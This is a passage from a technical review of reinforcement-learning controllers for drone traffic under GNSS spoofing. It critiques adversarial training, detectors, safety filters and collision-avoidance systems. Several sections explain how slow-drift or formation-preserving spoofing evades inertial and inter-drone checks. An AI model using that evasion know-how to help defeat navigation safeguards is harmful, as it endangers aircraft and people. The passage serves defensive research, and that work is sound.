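Zongo and colleagues train the controller on false observations without altering its actions, in airspace where every aircraft runs the same policy and reacts to the others. Their method addresses two gaps in the single-drone work, which trains mainly against altered actions and has obstacles that follow preset paths. Zongo's website lists the paper as under review for the 2026 Conference on Decision and Control.

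### Corruption at rate R

Let $S$ be an aircraft's true traffic picture, the table of data on itself and up to five neighbours. At each step, the aircraft receives the true picture with probability $1-R$ and a false picture $\Xi$ with probability $R$:

$$\tilde S=\begin{cases}S & \text{with probability } 1-R\\ \Xi & \text{with probability } R,\end{cases}\qquad |\Xi_{ij}-S_{ij}|\le\kappa_{ij}.$$

The corruption rate $R$ sets how often the data are falsified, and the bounds $\kappa$ given earlier limit how far each entry can be from its true value, for example to 60 m for each position coordinate.

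This model is called R-contamination. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use it for uncertain transitions, where the aircraft would sometimes actually end up somewhere unexpected. Zongo and colleagues apply it to observations, which gives Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial model with an intermittent attack.

The simulated adversary chooses a false picture separately for each observing aircraft, so it has more freedom than a spoofer. A drone whose receiver has been spoofed broadcasts the same false position to all its neighbours. The adversary can make that drone appear 60 m too far west to one neighbour and 60 m too far east to another at the same time.

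### The picture with the lowest value

The adversary looks for the permitted picture that the critic rates worst, meaning the one with the lowest $V(\Xi)$. Searching for it exactly would be slow, because $V$ is a neural network and training needs a new false picture for every step of every aircraft. Zongo and colleagues instead approximate the critic by a straight line around the true picture:

$$V(\Xi)\approx V(S)+\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial V}{\partial S_{ij}}\,(\Xi_{ij}-S_{ij}).$$

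Each entry now contributes its own term, so the adversary can minimise the terms one at a time. If the value rises with an entry, it lowers the entry as far as $\kappa$ allows, and if the value falls, it raises the entry. The result is a closed formula:

$$\Xi^*=S-\kappa\odot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla V(S)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. On a poster about the work, Zongo and colleagues picture the permitted observations as a box around the true one, with the attack moving to the corner of lowest value.

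This is the one-step sign method with the critic's value in place of the policy's loss. It needs only one gradient calculation and no adversary network.

For example, suppose a neighbour is 200 m east of a drone and the value falls by 0.0005 for every metre they get closer. The formula moves the neighbour 60 m west and the drone 60 m east, so they appear 80 m apart. The linear estimate of the fall in value is $120\times0.0005=0.06$. The real fall is probably much larger, because 80 m is inside the 100 m limit, where the reward adds a penalty of 1 per step.

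### How accurate the formula is

Zongo and colleagues bound the error in this estimate of the worst-case value. If the critic's gradient changes by at most $L_V$ times the distance between two pictures, then

$$\text{error}\le\frac{L_V}{2}\,\lVert\kappa\rVert_2^2.$$

The bound is second-order, so halving every entry of $\kappa$ cuts it to a quarter. But the bound is reassuring only when $\kappa$ is small, and here $\kappa$ is large. Six aircraft have 12 position coordinates, so position errors alone make $\lVert\kappa\rVert_2^2$ equal to $12\times60^2=43{,}200$ square metres. Suppose the critic's slope steepens from 0 to 0.01 per metre over 100 m, which is plausible near the NMAC limit. Then $L_V$ is at least 0.0001 and the bound is at least 2.16, about twice the penalty for a step inside that limit.

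The bound also assumes a smooth critic, but Zongo and colleagues use a critic with a common type of network layer whose slope jumps at certain input values, and no finite $L_V$ holds across a jump. They acknowledge this and give a replacement bound, $G\lVert\kappa\rVert_2$, where $G$ is the largest change in the gradient anywhere in the box. With $\lVert\kappa\rVert_2$ at about 208 m, a gradient change of 0.005 per metre allows an error of about 1.

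They add that $G$ is zero, and the formula exact, if the whole box lies within one of the critic's flat pieces. But the network contains an attention layer, which computes each neighbour's weight from the inputs, so its pieces are curved and an exact result is unlikely. The abstract claims second-order accuracy, but this does not hold for this critic when the box contains a jump.

A less accurate attack can still be useful for training, though the false pictures it produces may be far from the worst ones the model permits.

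### Two phases of training

Training starts with accurate data and introduces false pictures later.

1. PPO trains a nominal policy and its critic with $R=0$. Zongo and colleagues then freeze both networks and call the policy the teacher.
2. A second policy and critic train on corrupted pictures, with $R$ taken from a curriculum of 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.5. The frozen critic supplies the gradient for the false pictures.

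Freezing the critic keeps the attack steady, which avoids the moving-target problem of two networks learning against each other. But the attack keeps targeting the nominal policy's weaknesses, so it does not reveal different ones that the new policy may develop.

The second phase computes rewards from the aircraft's true positions, so a false picture does harm only through the actions it causes. The formal objective instead gives each false picture the value $V(\Xi)$, as though the traffic were where the picture shows it. This would suit Wang and Zou's uncertain transitions better than spoofing. The training loop is therefore more realistic than the objective that motivates it, except in how it chooses the false pictures.

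### The same decision on both pictures

The second phase adds two penalties to PPO. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities $p$ differs from another set $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_u p(u)\ln\frac{p(u)}{q(u)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the policy's action probabilities are the same on the true and false pictures. If a policy slows down with 30% probability, holds speed with 60% and speeds up with 10% on the true picture, and the false picture changes these to 20%, 70% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.03.

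The invariance penalty is the divergence between the policy's decisions on the true and false pictures, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(S)\Vert\pi(\Xi^*))$. It discourages the policy from changing its decision because of false data. The anchoring penalty is the divergence between the teacher's decision and the new policy's decision on the true picture, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi(S)\Vert\pi(S))$. It keeps the new policy close to behaviour that works when data are accurate. Both penalties have a weight of 0.01.

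The invariance and anchoring penalties conflict. When a neighbour is really 210 m away and a false picture shows it at 90 m, the invariance penalty pushes the policy to make the same decision at both distances. But the policy cannot distinguish false pictures from true ones, so it has to make that same decision when a neighbour really is 90 m away. The teacher presumably brakes much more readily at 90 m than at 210 m, and the anchoring penalty pushes the new policy to do the same. Training with both penalties probably produces a policy that reacts more gradually as traffic gets closer.

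The invariance penalty resembles one that Zhang and colleagues derived for PPO, but theirs covers every permitted false observation, while Zongo and colleagues compare the true picture with only one corner of the box. The 12 position coordinates alone give the box 4,096 corners. A policy could make nearly the same decision at the chosen corner as on the true picture, yet a very different one at another corner.

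### What the penalty guarantees

Zongo and colleagues use the divergence to bound the loss that false data can cause. Let $B$ be the average divergence between decisions on true and false pictures, and let $Q_{\max}$ be the largest absolute value of $Q(S,u)$. The loss from one decision made on a false picture is the difference in each action's probability times that action's value, summed over actions. This is at most $2Q_{\max}$ times the total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality limits to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. Averaging over situations then gives a loss of at most $Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$ per false picture.

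False pictures arrive with probability $R$ at every future step, so the discounted losses add up to at most

$$\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}.$$

The limit grows in proportion to $R$. This dependence is the main addition to the bound that Zhang and colleagues proved for attacks at every step. The new limit also uses the average divergence instead of the largest.

With the discount at 0.99, $R$ at 0.35 and $B$ at 0.01, the limit is about $4.9\,Q_{\max}$. Two values between $-Q_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ can differ by at most $2Q_{\max}$, so this limit rules nothing out. The guarantee becomes informative only when $B$ is below about 0.0017. In the example above, a $B$ of 0.0017 would let a false picture lower the probability of slowing down from 30% to about 27%. Because the rewards in this simulation are never positive, the bound can be halved, but the greatest possible difference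 also halves, so the threshold for $B$ stays the same. Zongo and colleagues do not report what $B$ their training reached.

The statement also does not match its proof. The paper applies the limit to the gap between $V$ and the robust value, which rates a false picture at $V(\Xi)$. A policy that always holds speed ignores its input, so $B$ and the limit are both zero. But traffic that appears closer still has a lower value, so the gap is not zero. If the false picture lowers the value by 0.06, as in the earlier example, the gap at $R=0.35$ is about 0.02. The robust gap depends on $\kappa$ and the critic's slope, which the penalty does not control.

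The proof actually limits the loss from acting on false pictures, which matters more to an operator. The argument works for that loss if $B$ is an average over the situations that aircraft meet while under attack. Training measures $B$ on the training flights, at the corruption rates used in training.

The limit is weaker still with many aircraft, because the proof covers one decision-maker and assumes the rest of the traffic behaves normally. If 20 aircraft act on false pictures at once, their divergences add up, and each would have to keep $B$ below about 0.00008 for the guarantee to be informative. The penalty may well be useful in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from the simulation.

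### Results in BlueSky

Zongo and colleagues ran their tests in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, on the two crossing and merging routes described earlier. Drones modelled on Amazon's MK30 enter each route at random times, at least 30 seconds apart. The policy controls only speed, so it resolves conflicts by changing when each drone reaches the crossing or merging point.

They flew the nominal and robust policies for 100 episodes and counted NMACs at corruption rates between 0 and 1.

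| | Nominal policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate data | Almost no NMACs | Almost no NMACs |
| NMACs stay near zero up to | $R\approx0.25$ | $R\approx0.35$ |
| NMACs per episode at $R=0.95$ | About 18 | About 5 |

The robust policy also kept a larger minimum distance between aircraft at every corruption rate, and its lead grew as $R$ rose.

The improvement at high rates is large, but the remaining risk would be unacceptable in service. A later study of the same airspace had about 65 aircraft in each episode. If traffic was similar here, 5 NMACs would involve up to 10 aircraft, or about 15% of flights. The robust policy also stayed nearly free of NMACs only up to a rate below the 0.5 used in training.

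Results at high rates are more informative about spoofing than results at low rates, because false pictures occur independently at each step and so form long runs only when the rate is high. The average run lasts 1.5 steps at $R=0.35$ and 20 steps at $R=0.95$. Even at $R=0.95$, the attack recalculates the error at each step, whereas a spoofer might hold a constant bias or let a position drift gradually. Neither policy was exposed to constant or gradually drifting errors.

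Random timing also makes the attack weaker than it could be. If these policies are as vulnerable to well-timed attacks as the controller Wang and colleagues tested, an attacker who chose when to attack could do serious damage at $R=0.25$, where the nominal policy appears safe.

Zongo and colleagues write that both policies flew under the same conditions, but don't say which critic produced the false pictures in the tests. If it was the frozen one, the attacks on both policies were computed from the nominal policy's critic, which the robust policy had practised against in training. Part of the difference between 18 and 5 could then come from the choice of attack. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks based on the critic from training can be weak, and proposed an attack that needs no critic and instead searches for the false observation that changes the policy's decision most. Their attack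 would test the invariance penalty directly.

It is also unclear what the extra safety costs. The study reports no flight times, and the reward has no term for delay.

### Removing one penalty at a time

Zongo and colleagues trained two more policies, each without one of the penalties. The policy with invariance but no anchoring had many NMACs even with accurate data. They conclude that training for consistent decisions without a stable reference destroys what the network has learned. A policy can most easily make the same decision on true and false pictures by ignoring the traffic, and without the teacher there is less to prevent this.

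This effect is surprisingly strong for a penalty with a weight of only 0.01. A divergence of 0.03 would add 0.0003 to the training loss. The divergence can be much larger, though, when a false picture reverses a confident decision. Zongo and colleagues average over episodes and do not mention repeated training runs, so one unlucky run might also explain the result.

The policy with anchoring but no invariance did well at low corruption rates but became much worse above about $R=0.5$, so the invariance penalty seems to matter most when false pictures are very common. At lower rates, most of the advantage over the nominal policy may come simply from training on false pictures. Testing a policy with neither penalty would help settle this, but the comparison did not include one.

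It also doesn't include a rival robust method. Training with ordinary errors is an obvious candidate, since it requires no attack. Fremond, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution under uncertain perturbations*, trained conflict-resolution policies with position noise, lost communications and sensor defects. Their most resilient policy had a third as many critical safety violations as one trained in ideal conditions. Their traffic and measures differ from those in BlueSky, so the figures cannot be used to rank the two methods, but they make it doubtful that a policy needs training on worst-case traffic pictures to improve this much.

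### False alarms or hidden conflicts?

A more basic problem is that the formula for the false picture minimizes the picture's value, and traffic has a low value when it looks dangerous. The attack therefore tends to produce false alarms. To hide a conflict, an attacker needs a picture that looks safe, which usually has a high value.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, the most harmful false picture is the one that causes the worst action in the true situation:

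$$\min_{\Xi}\ \sum_u \pi(u\mid\Xi)\,Q(S,u).$$

In this invented example, a drone is closing on a neighbour 90 m away and ought to brake:

| | Slow down | Hold speed | Speed up | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value of the action | −2 | −4 | −6 | |
| Probability if the picture looks dangerous | 90% | 8% | 2% | −2.24 |
| Probability if the picture looks safe | 10% | 60% | 30% | −4.40 |

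The safe-looking picture does far more harm. But if the critic assigns a value of −5 to the dangerous-looking picture and −0.5 to the safe-looking one, an adversary that minimises $V(\Xi)$ chooses the dangerous-looking picture, and the drone brakes as it should.

Training on such pictures could even make the policy more vulnerable to a spoofer who hides conflicts by making traffic appear farther away than it is. Suppose a neighbour is really 90 m away in 1% of steps and 210 m away in 10%, and the attack makes it appear 120 m closer. At $R=0.35$, 84% of the pictures that show a neighbour at 90 m are then false alarms, so the policy has reason to respond to them less strongly. A picture that shows a neighbour at 210 m comes from one that is really 210 m or 330 m away, never 90 m. The policy therefore learns that traffic is at least as far away as it appears.

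Two features of the method counter this. One is the invariance penalty, which pushes the policy's decisions at 210 m and 90 m towards each other. It does so whichever distance is true, so it also limits how much the decision changes when a neighbour at 90 m appears to be at 210 m. This helps only if the shared decision is cautious enough.

The other is an accident of the linear approximation, which always shifts each entry by the full permitted amount. If the two crossing drones from the earlier example are going to pass 50 m apart, and the critic's value depends mainly on the passing distance, the formula shifts the entries to reduce that distance. The permitted errors can change it by up to 170 m, so the attack overshoots and hides an NMAC by making the drones appear to pass 120 m apart on the other side. An exact search for the lowest value would have stopped at a passing distance of zero.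 Training therefore probably includes some hidden conflicts, although the formula isn't designed to produce them.

False alarms can also cause real conflicts, so an attack that mostly raises them may still be severe, and there is some evidence that the value-minimising attack is. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested a nominal policy in the same airspace against an adversary that hides danger by making aircraft seem farther apart and moving away from each other. In that study $R$ scales the size of the error instead of its frequency, so the two studies are most comparable near $R=1$, where almost every picture contains the full error. Hiding danger caused 0.67 NMACs per episode at $R=1$, compared with about 18 at $R=0.95$ for the value-minimising attack.

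Taken at face value, these counts suggest that the value-minimising attack is much more dangerous than the other, but they may not be comparable. Zongo and Wei assume that headings stay correct, because onboard magnetic and inertial sensors supply them, and may have trained a new nominal policy. They also found that making traffic look closer than it was raised NMACs only from 0.02 per episode with accurate data to 0.08. False alarms alone therefore probably don't explain the count of 18, and false headings or errors that keep changing direction may account for much of it.

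Zongo and Wei leave tests of the robust policy to future work. Until someone tests it against an attack designed to hide conflicts, its lower NMAC count is evidence of protection only against the kind of false picture it trained on. Learning to discount alarms may also have made it slower to react to a real one.

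## Defences that detect, correct or override

A hardened policy still receives the false position and must act well despite it. Other defences are designed to stop the false position before it reaches the policy, or to override the policy's command before it causes a collision. The earliest of these work inside the satellite receiver.

### Authenticating the signal

A receiver needs two kinds of information to compute its position, and an attacker can falsify either. The navigation message gives the satellite's orbit and clock time. The arrival time of the spreading code, a pattern built into the signal, gives the distance to the satellite.

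Civilian receivers can check that navigation messages from Europe's Galileo satellites are authentic using Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. Each satellite sends an authentication tag with its data and discloses the key for that tag later. When the key arrives, the receiver calculates its own version of the tag and compares it with the one it stored. A forger cannot produce a valid tag in time because the key is still secret when the satellite sends the data.

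OSNMA does not protect the measured distance to a satellite. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can retransmit the genuine message with false code timing, and the authentication tags will still be valid. Delaying one satellite's signal by a tenth of a microsecond adds 30 m to the measured distance.

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service addresses this gap by checking the code as well.

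1. The receiver downloads short pieces of an encrypted Galileo code in advance, locked with OSNMA keys that the satellites have not yet disclosed.
2. During the flight, it records the signal at the moments when the satellites transmit those pieces.
3. When a key arrives, it unlocks the matching piece and looks for it in the recording, at the expected delay.

In the simulator that Wang, Zhang and colleagues built, the pieces last 4 to 16 milliseconds and occur every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, so the receiver checks between 0.4% and 16% of the signal. The result also comes late. If the key arrives after 30 seconds, a drone flying at 20 m/s has already travelled 600 m. The service can therefore detect a lasting attack, but it may not prevent a collision soon after the attack begins.

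Internal testing of the service started in December 2025, and the European GNSS Service Centre expects nearly all Galileo satellites to transmit the encrypted code by the end of 2026. The Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) describes a plan to authenticate GPS navigation data as well.

Authentication on one drone covers only that drone's position, so a spoofed neighbour without it will still broadcast a false one. A genuine signal can also fail the check if it is weak, for instance between tall buildings. If the receiver then discards the satellite and fewer than four remain, it can no longer compute a full position, so the false alarm has the same effect as jamming. Wang, Zhang and colleagues test receivers and their computing load, but without a flight controller.

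### Comparing the position with other sensors

A drone can use an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration, to calculate its movement without satellites. If the reported position jumps 100 m in a second while the sensor registers steady flight, the position is probably false.

Slow errors are harder to detect because the inertial estimate's own error also grows with time. A constant accelerometer error $a$ produces a position error of $\tfrac12 a t^2$. If $a$ is 0.01 m/s², that is 18 m after one minute and 72 m after two. An attacker who moves the false position along the same curve produces the same disagreement as an imperfect accelerometer, so a check that allows for the sensor's normal error will also miss the attack.

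The drift of 2 m per second in the earlier example is easier to catch, because after 30 seconds the position is wrong by 60 m and the inertial estimate by only 4.5 m. But a check that compares one second at a time would find a difference of about 2 m, which ordinary receiver noise can also produce. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) cites a spoofing algorithm that varies slowly to evade several satellite–inertial checks. Panda and colleagues also note that gradual attacks remain difficult to detect when their power and motion look normal to the receiver.

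A camera or a ground-based radio signal can provide a position that does not drift. The drone might match its camera image to satellite photographs of its reported location, or use signals from mobile-phone masts. These checks miss errors smaller than the accuracy of the second source. If imprecise mast signals require an alarm threshold of 100 m, a 60 m error goes unnoticed.

Drones can also measure the distance between them by radio and compare it with the distance between their reported positions. This exposes many of the unequal errors that create or hide conflicts. It cannot detect spoofing that shifts both reported positions by the same distance in the same direction, because the two distances still agree. The drones may then hit buildings or traffic outside the group. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) treats such attacks as a structural blind spot and considers defences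 based on absolute reference points.

*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) detects spoofing from traces that the transmitter's location leaves in the drones' distance measurements and the signals' frequency shifts. These traces arise because a nearby transmitter's signals reach the drones along noticeably different paths. In simulation, the strength of this evidence fell with the square of the transmitter's distance, so an attacker can cut it to a quarter by moving twice as far away. It rose with the fourth power of the swarm's size and was about 123 times as strong for a 300 m swarm as for a 90 m one. The method also needs a group of drones that share raw measurements, so a lone delivery drone cannot use it.

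In one test with 16 turning drones and 1 m of measurement noise, three versions of an earlier detector left undetected areas of 1.36 to 5.47 km², while the new detector left a single map cell undetected. The new detector's false-alarm rate depends partly on an assumption about how long measurement errors persist, and an operator could get that assumption wrong.

*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* monitors the controller's critic instead of the signal. The detector tracks the critic's value estimates and continually updates the probability that their pattern has changed, without waiting for a fixed number of samples. Panda and Guo report higher accuracy, fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than with conventional spoofing detectors. However, like the online value comparison suggested for policy switching, the detector could flag heavier traffic as an attack,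 and a hidden conflict may not lower the values.

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise many false alarms. Suppose it checks a flight every three seconds and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of checks. If these errors are independent, about 18% of ten-minute flights will have at least one false alarm. If spoofers attack one flight in 10,000, only about one in 1,800 of the flights with an alarm is under attack.

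The consequences depend on what the drone does next. Sudden braking can cause the chain of conflicts described earlier. Ignoring satellite signals for a minute would add an 18 m error in the inertial example. Switching to a more cautious policy might cause only a delay, but no published test appears to connect one of these detectors to an action-robust controller and count the resulting conflicts.

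### Learning a corrected state

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer a description of the drone's state from its recent sensor data. The policy acts on this description and never receives the raw position directly.

In the first of two training stages, a teacher network receives the sensor readings along with facts available only in simulation: which sensor is under attack, how large the false offset is and how long it lasts. The teacher condenses these inputs into 20 variables, each with an estimate of uncertainty, and PPO trains the policy to fly the drone using this summary.

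A real drone does not know these facts about the attack. In the second stage, a student network therefore learns to produce the same summary from the previous 200 sensor readings. With $l$ as the student's summary, $\bar l$ as the teacher's and $a(\cdot)$ as the policy's action, training minimises

$$\lVert l-\bar l\rVert^2+\lVert a(l)-a(\bar l)\rVert^2+\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}.$$

The first term penalises differences between the summaries, the second differences between the resulting actions, and the third mistakes about the type of attack. The policy stays the same, and only the student runs alongside it on the real drone.

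The recent readings allow correction because they can be inconsistent with each other. If the reported position moves 10 m east while the velocity readings show a hovering drone, the student can learn to give the position less weight. ARMOR is partly a learned version of the inertial check, and probably has similar limits. If the drone records 50 readings per second, a history of 200 readings covers four seconds. Five seconds after a sudden, constant shift, every position in that history contains the same shift, so the positions are consistent again. A continuing drift still leaves an inconsistency, which is smaller when the drift is slower.

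Dash and colleagues tested ARMOR on a simulated quadcopter flying to random destinations. They compared it with RARL, the adversarial method of Pinto and colleagues, and with a hybrid recovery policy (HRP), which uses a learned policy in unsafe zones and a conventional stabilising controller elsewhere. A flight counted as a success if it ended within 5 m of the destination, and as a crash if the drone exceeded preset safety limits. The table gives the success rate followed by the crash rate.

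| GPS attack | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of 1–20 m for up to 60 s | 40% / 50% | 82% / 0% | 87% / 0% |
| Slow ramps and small steps | 58.5% / 22% | 63.2% / 18.4% | 80.7% / 0% |
| Drift, after training only on gyroscope attacks | Not compared | 5% / 70% | 70% / 5% |

ARMOR's lead over RARL is small against ordinary drift. With 100 flights for each method, a difference of 5 percentage points would be about one standard error, and both methods kept the average deviation from the correct position at about 0.1 m. ARMOR's advantage is much clearer against slow attacks and against attacks on a sensor that was not attacked during training. But its average deviation under slow attacks was 3.2 m, which suggests that it has more trouble correcting gradual errors.

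These results do not show whether ARMOR is better than action-robust training. Pinto and colleagues' original adversary pushes the robot, whereas Dash and colleagues apparently trained their RARL policies on false sensor data. Neither adversary shares control of the drone's commands. Dash and colleagues also did not combine ARMOR with an action-robust policy.

Mistaking normal data for an attack seems to do little harm in this task. In training without attacks, ARMOR and a policy without ARMOR's encoders reached nearly the same reward, about 2,200. Under attack, ARMOR reached a reward of about 2,100 in fewer than 600,000 steps, while RARL took nearly 1.2 million.

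But the quadcopter flew alone, with a false GPS offset of at most 20 m. In traffic, ARMOR could correct the drone's own position but not its neighbours' positions, because the drone does not have their accelerometer readings. The neighbours would have to correct their own positions before broadcasting them.

### Resolving conflicts from the ground

A ground-based traffic-management service can take over decisions from each drone's own controller. *Adaptive Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Solver for Tactical Conflict Resolution* (Fremond, Xu and Inalhan) uses PPO to train such a service to issue speed and flight-level instructions.

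Fremond and colleagues (2026) used a transformer, a network that can weigh information about many aircraft at once. All aircraft share one policy, which decides separately for each one. Some traffic is non-cooperative, so the service can control only some of the aircraft in a conflict.

The threefold reduction in critical safety violations mentioned earlier comes from tests with non-cooperative traffic. The policy had trained on combinations of position noise, lost communications and sensor defects. It also coped with a mix of cooperative and non-cooperative aircraft when the non-cooperative ones had fixed intentions. It did somewhat worse when all the traffic was non-cooperative and could change its intentions. Flights among airliners and private aircraft remained hazardous, because the service looked only a short time ahead and had too little time to react.

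Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to testing an outside safeguard together with a robust policy. However, no attacker chooses the disturbances, so the result does not show how the service would handle spoofing. A ground service that relies on the drones' own reports receives the same false positions as the drones. It could check those positions independently with ground radar, if the radar can detect small drones at low altitude.

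*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* found little benefit from training on position noise alone. A policy trained with random position noise and one trained without it had similar numbers of losses of separation, and both generally had fewer than a geometric method. The larger gain that Fremond and colleagues report may therefore come mainly from training with lost messages and defective sensors. Policies trained with either kind of noise still need to be tested against a lasting bias.

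A false alarm on the ground could affect several aircraft. An unnecessary instruction to slow down delays one drone, and the service may then have to slow the drones behind it. A count of safety violations does not include these delays.

### Filtering unsafe commands

A safety filter checks the policy's command just before the aircraft carries it out. One common type uses a control barrier function, $h$, which is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the safety limit. For each command $\pi$ from the policy, the filter finds the closest command $u$ that satisfies a condition on how fast $h$ may fall:

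$$\min_u \lVert u-\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\kappa\,h(x).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and the positive number $\kappa$ sets how quickly the aircraft may approach the limit.

Suppose one drone follows another, and $h$ is their distance $d$ minus 100 m. The condition then limits the speed at which the gap closes to

$$\kappa\,(d-100).$$

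With $\kappa=0.1$ per second, the drones may close at up to 5 m/s when they are 150 m apart, but not at all when they are 100 m apart. If the data are accurate and the drone can brake hard enough, the distance never falls below 100 m.

Now suppose false positions make the gap appear 120 m longer than it is:

| True distance | Reported distance | Closing speed allowed by true distance | Closing speed the filter allows |
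|---|---|---|---|
| 270 m | 390 m | 17 m/s | 29 m/s |
| 150 m | 270 m | 5 m/s | 17 m/s |
| 100 m | 220 m | 0 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 0 m | 120 m | Already collided | 2 m/s |

If the drones were actually 150 m apart, the filter would approve a closing speed of 17 m/s, which would bring them within 100 m of each other in about three seconds. The calculation is correct for the reported positions, but its guarantee does not apply to the aircraft's true positions.

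The filter can allow for false positions if their maximum error is known. For errors of up to 120 m, subtracting another 120 m from the reported distance gives a safe closing-speed limit of $\kappa(d-220)$. But the drones must then keep 220 m apart even when their data are accurate. At 20 m/s, the route carries one drone every 11 seconds instead of every 5, which is less than half as much traffic.

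Dash and colleagues also argue that control barrier functions and shields, which block actions that designers have defined as unsafe, are unreliable when sensor data is false. They infer this from how the methods work and did not test either one. Zongo and Wei's study of runtime filtering did not include the robust policy. A filter with an error margin could protect a robust policy from occasional bad decisions, but it could also override good ones. If the 120 m error were reversed, a true gap of 270 m would appear to be 150 m, and even the ordinary filter would reduce a safe closing speed of 17 m/s to 5 m/s.

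### Measuring distance independently

Airliners carry a last defence, TCAS, which measures the distance to another aircraft without using satellite positions, so counterfeit satellite signals do not change the measurement. TCAS sends a radio query to the other aircraft's transponder and times the reply. It then subtracts the transponder's known delay and calculates the distance from the signal's travel time. For aircraft 150 m apart, the round trip takes one microsecond.

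ACAS Xu, a newer system for larger remotely piloted aircraft, combines transponder queries with ADS-B and onboard radar. It has to combine them without letting a false broadcast distort the independent measurement. If radar gives a distance of 90 m, a false broadcast gives 210 m and a tracker simply averages them, the result is 150 m and the NMAC remains hidden. ACAS Xu compares its sources to establish which measurements belong to the same aircraft, but if they disagree widely, the tracker may still be unable to determine which is correct.

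Small delivery drones generally carry neither air-to-air radar nor equipment to query transponders. The drones that Zongo and colleagues simulate rely on Remote ID, so they have no second measurement of the distance to their neighbours. TCAS on an airliner cannot protect against a drone without a transponder, because the drone cannot reply to its queries. Small radars and cameras could fill part of this gap, but they would add weight and use power.

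False alarms matter because the collision-avoidance system acts late and forcefully. An unnecessary climb can take a drone out of its assigned layer and towards traffic above it. The policy may also react to the climb, for instance by changing speed just as another aircraft is avoiding the drone. To measure this interaction, researchers would need to fly the same traffic with the robust policy alone, the collision-avoidance system alone and both together. The policy would receive false positions, and the collision-avoidance system would receive true ranges.

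## How much the simulation tests can establish

A simulation shows how a controller performs under the attacks and traffic its designers chose. How far the result applies to a real spoofer depends on how strong the simulated attack was, how many flights the researchers simulated and how many times they repeated the training.

### Three test designs

The three main studies of learned defences against false positions differ in nearly every part of their design:

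| | Panda and Guo | Panda and colleagues | Zongo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning aircraft | One, among obstacles on preset paths | One, among obstacles on preset paths | Many, sharing one policy |
| Attack | 50-step gradient attack; small random bias | Constant bias; obstacle-luring drift | One-step false traffic pictures at random steps |
| What the attacker knows | An imitation of the policy; nothing for the bias | Nothing for the bias; true positions for the drift | The true traffic picture and a critic's weights |
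| Optimised against each defence? | Unclear for the gradient attack; no for the bias | No | Unclear |
| Controllers compared | Plain DDPG, PR-MDP, NR-MDP, adversarial learning | Plain DDPG, PR-MDP, NR-MDP, smoothness penalty, meta-learning | Nominal policy |
| Safety measure | Conflicts under the gradient attack; none for the bias | Conflicts, only between stages of the curriculum | NMACs and smallest true separation |
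| Test episodes | 100 | 100 per traffic density | 100 |
| Independent training runs | Not reported | Ten for the action-robust policies; not reported for the final comparison | Not reported |

Only Zongo and colleagues count near misses among aircraft that react to each other, and only the two single-drone studies use a lasting position error. None of the studies therefore measures how such an error affects aircraft that react to each other.

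Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover an attacker who keeps pushing the reported position in one direction. This happens in what they call a drag-off attack, where the spoofer matches the genuine signal, takes over the receiver's tracking and then moves the reported position away slowly enough for the motion to look plausible. They expect their policy's advantage over the nominal one to shrink as attacks become more persistent. They also accept that they cannot show their one-step attack is better for training than a multi-step attack or ordinary noise, because they compared their policy only with the nominal one.

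### Why a fixed attack can overstate robustness

Let $J(\pi,\nu)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under attack $\nu$. The worst case can never be better than the result of a single test:

$$\min_{\nu} J(\pi,\nu)\;\le\; J(\pi,\nu_{\text{test}}).$$

A policy's worst-case return can be no higher than its return under a test attack, so a bad result proves that the policy is vulnerable. A good result doesn't prove that the policy is robust, because the worst-case return may be far lower if the test attack is weak.

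If every attack in training and testing moves a drone's reported position 50 m east, a controller could learn to subtract 50 m and would then fly perfectly in the test. But if an attacker moved the position 50 m west, the controller's error would be 100 m, twice that of an undefended controller.

Testing a defended policy with a gradient attack computed against the plain policy can also make the defence look better than it is. A fair test therefore has to look for each policy's own weaknesses.

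### Learned adversaries

In 2021, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* introduced a method that freezes a finished policy and trains a second network to attack it.

1. The adversary observes the true state and proposes a change to the policy's observation.
2. The algorithm trims the change to fit the permitted budget.
3. The frozen policy acts on the false observation, and the simulator moves the robot from its true state.
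4. The adversary receives the policy's reward with the sign reversed, and PPO updates the adversary's network.

The adversary can learn to accept a small loss now to cause a larger one later, which a one-step gradient attack cannot do. It also needs no gradients from the policy, so the same procedure works on a defence that includes a path planner or a set of rules.

The paper illustrates the danger with a small grid containing a goal and several traps. The agent's policy is exactly optimal with accurate data and uses no neural network, so network errors cannot explain any failure. An adversary that could shift the agent's observed position by one square still made it walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy that also used its earlier observations almost eliminated the effect.

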